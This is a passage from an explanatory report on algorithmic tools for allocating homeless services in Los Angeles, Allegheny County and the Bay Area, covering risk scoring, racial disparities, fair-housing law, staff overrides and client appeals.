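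Tang and colleagues' estimates imply that their policy would have achieved nearly 60% more with the existing places in Los Angeles. Matching that under the old allocation would have taken nearly 60% more places, if new places helped people as much as the existing ones did on average. The model probably overstates the gain, but even a third of it would be equivalent to about 20% more places, which would almost certainly cost far more than a new allocation system.

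The number of places is less fixed over several years, and less fixed for governments than for the agencies that allocate them. In Los Angeles, the number of open supportive homes has recently risen, while state funding cuts have led to a pause in new rent subsidies. A legislature weighing such cuts can choose how many places to fund, which the agency cannot. However, more money does not always buy proportionally more housing, since extra rent subsidies may mainly increase competition for the same flats.

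Treating scarcity as given also carries a political risk. Liu and colleagues warn that predictive tools can make cost-cutting that keeps services scarce seem legitimate, and note that adding resources may serve an agency's goals better than reallocating the ones it has. An estimate of how many people would benefit from housing but cannot get it could instead support the case for adding more. In Tang and colleagues' method, the shadow price of a supportive home estimates how much good one more would do, so an agency that already calculates it could publish it when asking for funding.

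## What happens when agencies adopt or consider such tools?

The tools that homeless-services agencies have adopted in Los Angeles, Allegheny County and the San Francisco Bay Area score people by risk. Even an accurate risk score would rank Ruth above Martin, however little a place would help her. None of the studies of these tools reports a housing agency that allocates by estimated effect, and Johnston and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether practitioners had adopted such methods. In refugee placement, a leading American resettlement agency already uses software that compares a family's prospects in different locations.

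The record of the risk tools is still relevant because allocating services by their estimated effects would depend on the same databases, caseworkers and waiting lists.

Agencies also use predictions to find people at risk of homelessness before they lose their homes. County News describes a Los Angeles County resident who was offered a place in a prevention programme because an algorithm ranked her among those most at risk. The algorithm draws on data from six county departments. In *Homelessness prediction models in high-income countries*, Stängl, Baniunaite and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 models that predict who will become homeless and found that researchers had validated only two on outside data.

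### The new questionnaire in Los Angeles

The first step in replacing the VI-SPDAT in Los Angeles was to decide what a vulnerability score should predict. Rice and Young describe how a community advisory board of 21 people, most of whom had been homeless, helped make that decision. A client counted as vulnerable if any of these happened within two years of the assessment: an emergency or inpatient visit to a county hospital, a mental health crisis, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosed substance use disorder, or death.

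The researchers then used LASSO, a form of regression that drops questions that add little to the prediction, and it kept only nine. Caseworkers and clients had wanted a shorter interview, but the board rejected this version because it left out important questions about drug use and mental health. LASSO may drop a relevant question when it overlaps with another, so the researchers reran it on 1,000 random resamples of the data and showed the board every question that was kept at least once. The final version has 19 questions.

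On assessments held back for the final test, the 19-question version raised accuracy by 11%. Rice and Young also report that the share of vulnerable clients missed fell from 5.9% to 0.7% among Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% among Latino clients. They introduce these results as a comparison with the nine-question version, though their wording could also refer to the original VI-SPDAT. The error rates are surprisingly low, because a short questionnaire would normally have to classify almost everybody as vulnerable to miss under 1% of vulnerable people. The figures may instead be gaps between each group's rate and that of White clients.

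The test also used answers to the old questions, collected between 2015 and 2018. The board and the researchers have since reworded some of the 19 questions and changed how caseworkers ask them, so that clients feel safer disclosing things like drug use or time in jail. If more clients now disclose such things, the same score may indicate a different level of risk. Nine organisations piloted the new version and found it acceptable, but its accuracy needs measuring again.

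In 2025, Rice and Young wrote that LAHSA was moving to the new tool and that its effect on who gets housing was not yet known. By April 2026, the county was training staff to use it. LA County Homeless Services and Housing's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) describes the 19-question tool as the replacement for the VI-SPDAT. Results on who has been housed with it do not appear to be public yet.

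The effect may be smaller than the improvement in accuracy suggests, because a high score no longer puts someone first in line (The Markup, *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People*, 2024). A fairer score can bring more Black clients into the eligible pool, but other factors decide who in the pool gets a home. A comparison of placements before and after the scoring change would also be hard to interpret, because a new county department has taken over from LAHSA (LAist, *LA County launches new homelessness department*).

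### Why the racial gap persisted in Allegheny County

Allegheny County switched tools in 2020, and Cheng and colleagues studied what happened to racial disparities. The new tool, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, uses county records instead of an interview and does not use race as an input. The table gives the share of assessments that led to enrolment with a housing provider.

| Assessments | Black clients | White clients | Gap in points |
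|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 14.5% | 17.6% | 3.1 |
| After the switch | 19.5% | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| After the switch, fallback survey score used | 15.4% | 30.0% | 14.6 |

The new scores influenced decisions. Before the switch, people with high scores on the new tool (calculated in retrospect) were no more likely to be enrolled than similar people with low scores, but afterwards they were more likely to be. Enrolment rose for both Black and White clients, but the gap between them remained even though the two groups had similar scores.

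Much of it came from a fallback survey. The tool cannot estimate risk for people with little county data, so staff must use a short set of VI-SPDAT questions for people with thin records, people who have recently moved to the county or have not lived there consistently, and people fleeing domestic violence. Without the survey, a newcomer could be scored as low-risk only because the county had no record of their troubles. But White clients were more likely to have thin records, and 24.5% of them took the survey, compared with 11.8% of Black clients.

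A person who takes the survey gets two scores and the higher one counts, which gives them two chances of a high score. If the two scores were unrelated and each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, one score would average 5.5 and the higher of the two about 7.2. The two scores were uncorrelated in the county's data. Without the clients affected by the survey, the published figures imply a racial gap of only one to two points.

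Eligibility rules also contributed. White clients had higher rates of chronic homelessness and disability, which can qualify them for more programmes, though Black clients were more often veterans. Once Cheng and colleagues accounted for such differences, the racial gap among people who took the survey was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the estimate became less precise. The gap itself had not clearly shrunk.

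The study is too small to show that the switch made no difference. The gap grew by 0.7 points, with a margin of error of about ±4 points, so the true gap could have closed or more than doubled. The switch also came during the pandemic, when the county was changing its programmes for other reasons. Enrolment does not guarantee a home, and the figures combine supportive housing, rapid rehousing and transitional housing. One of the researchers led the tool's development, which makes the unflattering result more credible. The study does not show whether people fared better once they were served.

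### From a score to a payment in the Bay Area

In the Bay Area, a simple points system decides who gets priority for help to avoid homelessness. In *Serving Highest Needs*, Klingmann and Gross (2026) analysed about 55,000 applications to six local programmes, 78% of them in San Francisco. Applicants answer 14 to 20 questions and get points for circumstances such as having a disability or living without a lease. Those above a threshold get priority, as does anyone who has been homeless in the past two years. Caseworkers then contact them, check that they are eligible and decide how much to pay, usually towards overdue rent.

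Each programme sets its priority threshold according to its funding. When San Francisco raised its threshold from 8 points to 10 in September 2023, the share of applicants with priority fell from 73% to 60%. An applicant with 9 points was no longer eligible for priority, even though their risk had not changed.

Across the six programmes, 61% of applicants got priority. The share was 67% for Black applicants, 75% for applicants aged 18 to 24 and 49% for Asian applicants. But only 54% of the people with priority had received a payment by March 2026. Some no longer needed it, and staff could not reach others. Payment rates also differed between groups, which an equity analysis of the scores alone would have missed. Among people with priority, 60% of Hispanic applicants were paid, compared with 47% of White applicants and 44% of applicants aged 18 to 24. Applicants aged 18 to 24 were the most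 likely age group to get priority but had one of the lowest payment rates. In Oakland, 37% of recently homeless people with priority were paid, compared with 55% of the others.

Over both stages, Black and Hispanic applicants, young adults and families with children were among the most likely to be paid, at 37% to 38% compared with 33% overall. Whether that is fair depends on how many people in each group would have become homeless without the money. Klingmann and Gross do not measure this, and they warn that differences in priority may reflect real differences in risk.

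A scoring rule also cannot help people who never apply. Asian people were 17% of San Francisco's applicants but headed 31% of its poor renter households with very high rents. Language barriers, stigma or fear of contact with government could explain part of the difference, but so could a lower risk of homelessness that income and rent do not capture.

All Home, the non-profit that convened the design of the model, paid for the analysis. A second phase, now under way, will estimate the programmes' effect on homelessness, including for particular groups. Those estimates could provide the evidence needed to compare targeting by risk with targeting by effect.

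### What policymakers thought of causal allocation

Johnston and colleagues come closest to testing how an agency would respond to the causal methods. They interviewed 13 people who influence housing priorities in Los Angeles and showed them two of Tang and colleagues' policies. One equalised access to supportive housing across racial groups, and the other equalised exits from homelessness. The researchers presented both as helping about 300 more people leave homelessness.

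The policymakers were mostly open to such a tool. They hoped it would lighten the work of overstretched staff and reduce human bias, and many liked the predicted gains in equity. Nobody became more negative during the interview, and only one was still opposed at the end. But the interviewers chose not to focus on causal inference and its assumptions, and did not always correct misunderstandings about AI. Two members of the research team had also helped to design the policies. The interviews are therefore good evidence that policymakers want the promised benefits, but not that they would accept the method after examining how it works.

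The interviewees did not agree on a fairness goal. One felt more comfortable with equal access, because a model trained to equalise outcomes might carry over past neglect of Latino and Asian clients. Another objected to equal access because, in their view, not everyone needs supportive housing. These interviews suggest that opinion is more divided than Tang and colleagues found when they reported that Los Angeles policymakers judge fairness by access.

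Several of their doubts concern assumptions that the interviewers had left aside. One policymaker pointed out that the database may record only "disability" for both a client with a prosthetic leg and a client with schizophrenia. Caseworkers know the difference and may act on it, which can create hidden confounding. Another said that supportive homes vary in quality, so "supportive housing" is not a single treatment. Others described answers inflated to secure a home, and little follow-up once a client had been housed. Politicians sometimes intervene to get a particular person housed, regardless of the score. These accounts make it harder to believe that the Los Angeles records contain everything that influenced both placements and outcomes.

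Opinions on the first-come, first-served queues were mixed as well. In principle, clients could learn their place in line and how long they might wait. Some policymakers understood why people would want to know this, but feared that a missed date would destroy trust or that a very long wait would discourage people from engaging. Only two of the 13 interviewees had been homeless, so the interviews are weak evidence of what clients would prefer.

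### Can an agency use race in the rule?

US agencies would find it very hard to defend rules that treat people differently by race, such as the youth study's lower threshold for Black youth or Tang and colleagues' group-specific prices.

The Fair Housing Act bars housing discrimination on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin (HUD, 2026). Good intentions are a weak defence under the Act. In 1988, a federal appeals court held that a New York housing complex had broken it by using racial quotas, even though the quotas were meant to keep its tenants integrated.

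The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also binds public agencies. Courts uphold a government's use of race only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that race-conscious university admissions failed this test. Remedying specific, proven discrimination can meet it, but remedying general social disadvantage does not. A model's estimate that Black clients fare worse would probably not be enough on its own to justify using race.

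Different prices for men and women would also be risky, since sex is on the Act's list and courts scrutinise such rules closely. Age is not on the list, and the constitutional test for age-based rules is much more lenient. The youth study's provision for people under 17 would therefore be easier to defend than its racial rule, although other laws limit age discrimination in federally funded programmes.

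A rule that ignores race can still be unlawful if it has a *disparate impact*, meaning it harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* notes that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. Even if the agency justifies its rule, a plaintiff may still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy could achieve much the same goal, though Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that courts differ on who must prove this. Optimisation could give either side evidence, because it can search thousands of rules for one that houses as many people with a smaller disparity.

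The federal government is now retreating from this kind of enforcement. A 2025 executive order told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to the National Apartment Association's *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*. The association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules on discrimination in federally funded programmes, and that HUD has decided to prioritise claims of intentional discrimination. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its own disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act, and a HUD document from August still described this as a proposal.

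Deleting the regulations would not overturn the 2015 ruling, and people could still sue. States can also enforce their own laws. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that civil rights protections remain enforceable, according to NFHA (2026), a fair-housing advocacy group. The federal changes do reduce the pressure on agencies to correct unequal results. But none of this makes it safer to use race in an allocation rule, because the limits on treating individuals differently by race remain.

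Agencies can still measure results by race, correct questions that understate one group's needs, and choose between rules that apply equally to everyone. In the youth study, one such rule kept more than half of the estimated gain for the worst-off racial group. Choosing between such rules also carries some legal risk. In the 2015 ruling, the court accepted that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools, but warned that racial targets or quotas could raise constitutional problems. Choosing the less unequal of two equally effective rules is therefore safer than requiring equal rates of access by race.

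Alameda County hired consultants in 2024 to look for disparities in its assessment scores and to test the effects of changing its criteria (Focus Strategies, 2025). *Home by the Bay* (San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing, 2025) sets out the city's equity goals and a framework for tracking them. Such work has faced pressure through federal funding. Non-profit groups challenged new HUD grant conditions that they said targeted diversity and equity programmes, and a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down the conditions because the government had not adequately explained them (Law360, *HUD Grant Conditions Void For Failing APA, Judge Rules*).

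### Overrides, explanations and appeals

Nearly all the Los Angeles policymakers wanted a person to be able to overrule the algorithm. Johnston and colleagues point out that the gains they presented assume staff follow every recommendation.

Staff can undo a fairness rule by overriding even a few recommendations. Suppose an algorithm recommends 100 people from each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. If staff replace 20 of the people chosen from the first group with people from the second, they overrule only a tenth of the recommendations, but the rates of access become 8% and 12%. The staff may have had good reasons in every case. An agency that checked only the algorithm's recommendations would still report equal access for the two groups.

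Allegheny County gives caseworkers little discretion, because strict eligibility rules limit how far they can change someone's place on the waiting list. They have some discretion over the fallback survey, which they sometimes use outside the four situations that require it, but they must record why. These records also help with causal estimates. If a caseworker notes that a client has a relative nearby, a later analysis can take this into account.

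Staff may also defer too much to the tool. One Los Angeles policymaker worried that overworked caseworkers would treat a suggestion as a rule. But in the job-programme pilot that Liu and colleagues cite, caseworkers largely ignored the tool. An agency cannot know in advance which will happen, so it needs to track how often staff disagree with the recommendations and for which clients.

Clients have less power to challenge a decision. LAHSA's public page on coordinated entry has a heading for grievances, but clients can't easily contest a decision if they don't know how it was made. Johnston and colleagues report that the Los Angeles system withholds some information from clients to protect them, manage their expectations or prevent them from gaming the process.

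The three kinds of tool differ in how much a client could check. With the Bay Area's points system, an agency can show applicants which answers earned points and how far their score fell below the threshold. Allegheny County's scores depend on years of records from jails, hospitals and other services, which a client may never have seen and may contain mistakes. Under a policy based on estimated effects, a client challenging a decision would also have to contest a prediction of how they would fare in a home they have not been given.

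An appeal could still correct the facts behind that prediction. If a client's disability is missing from the database, the agency can add it and run the rule again. The agency could also review cases where a caseworker knows something the database has no field for. But clients with attentive caseworkers will find it easier to appeal, so an agency should check who appeals and who succeeds, just as it checks who gets a home.
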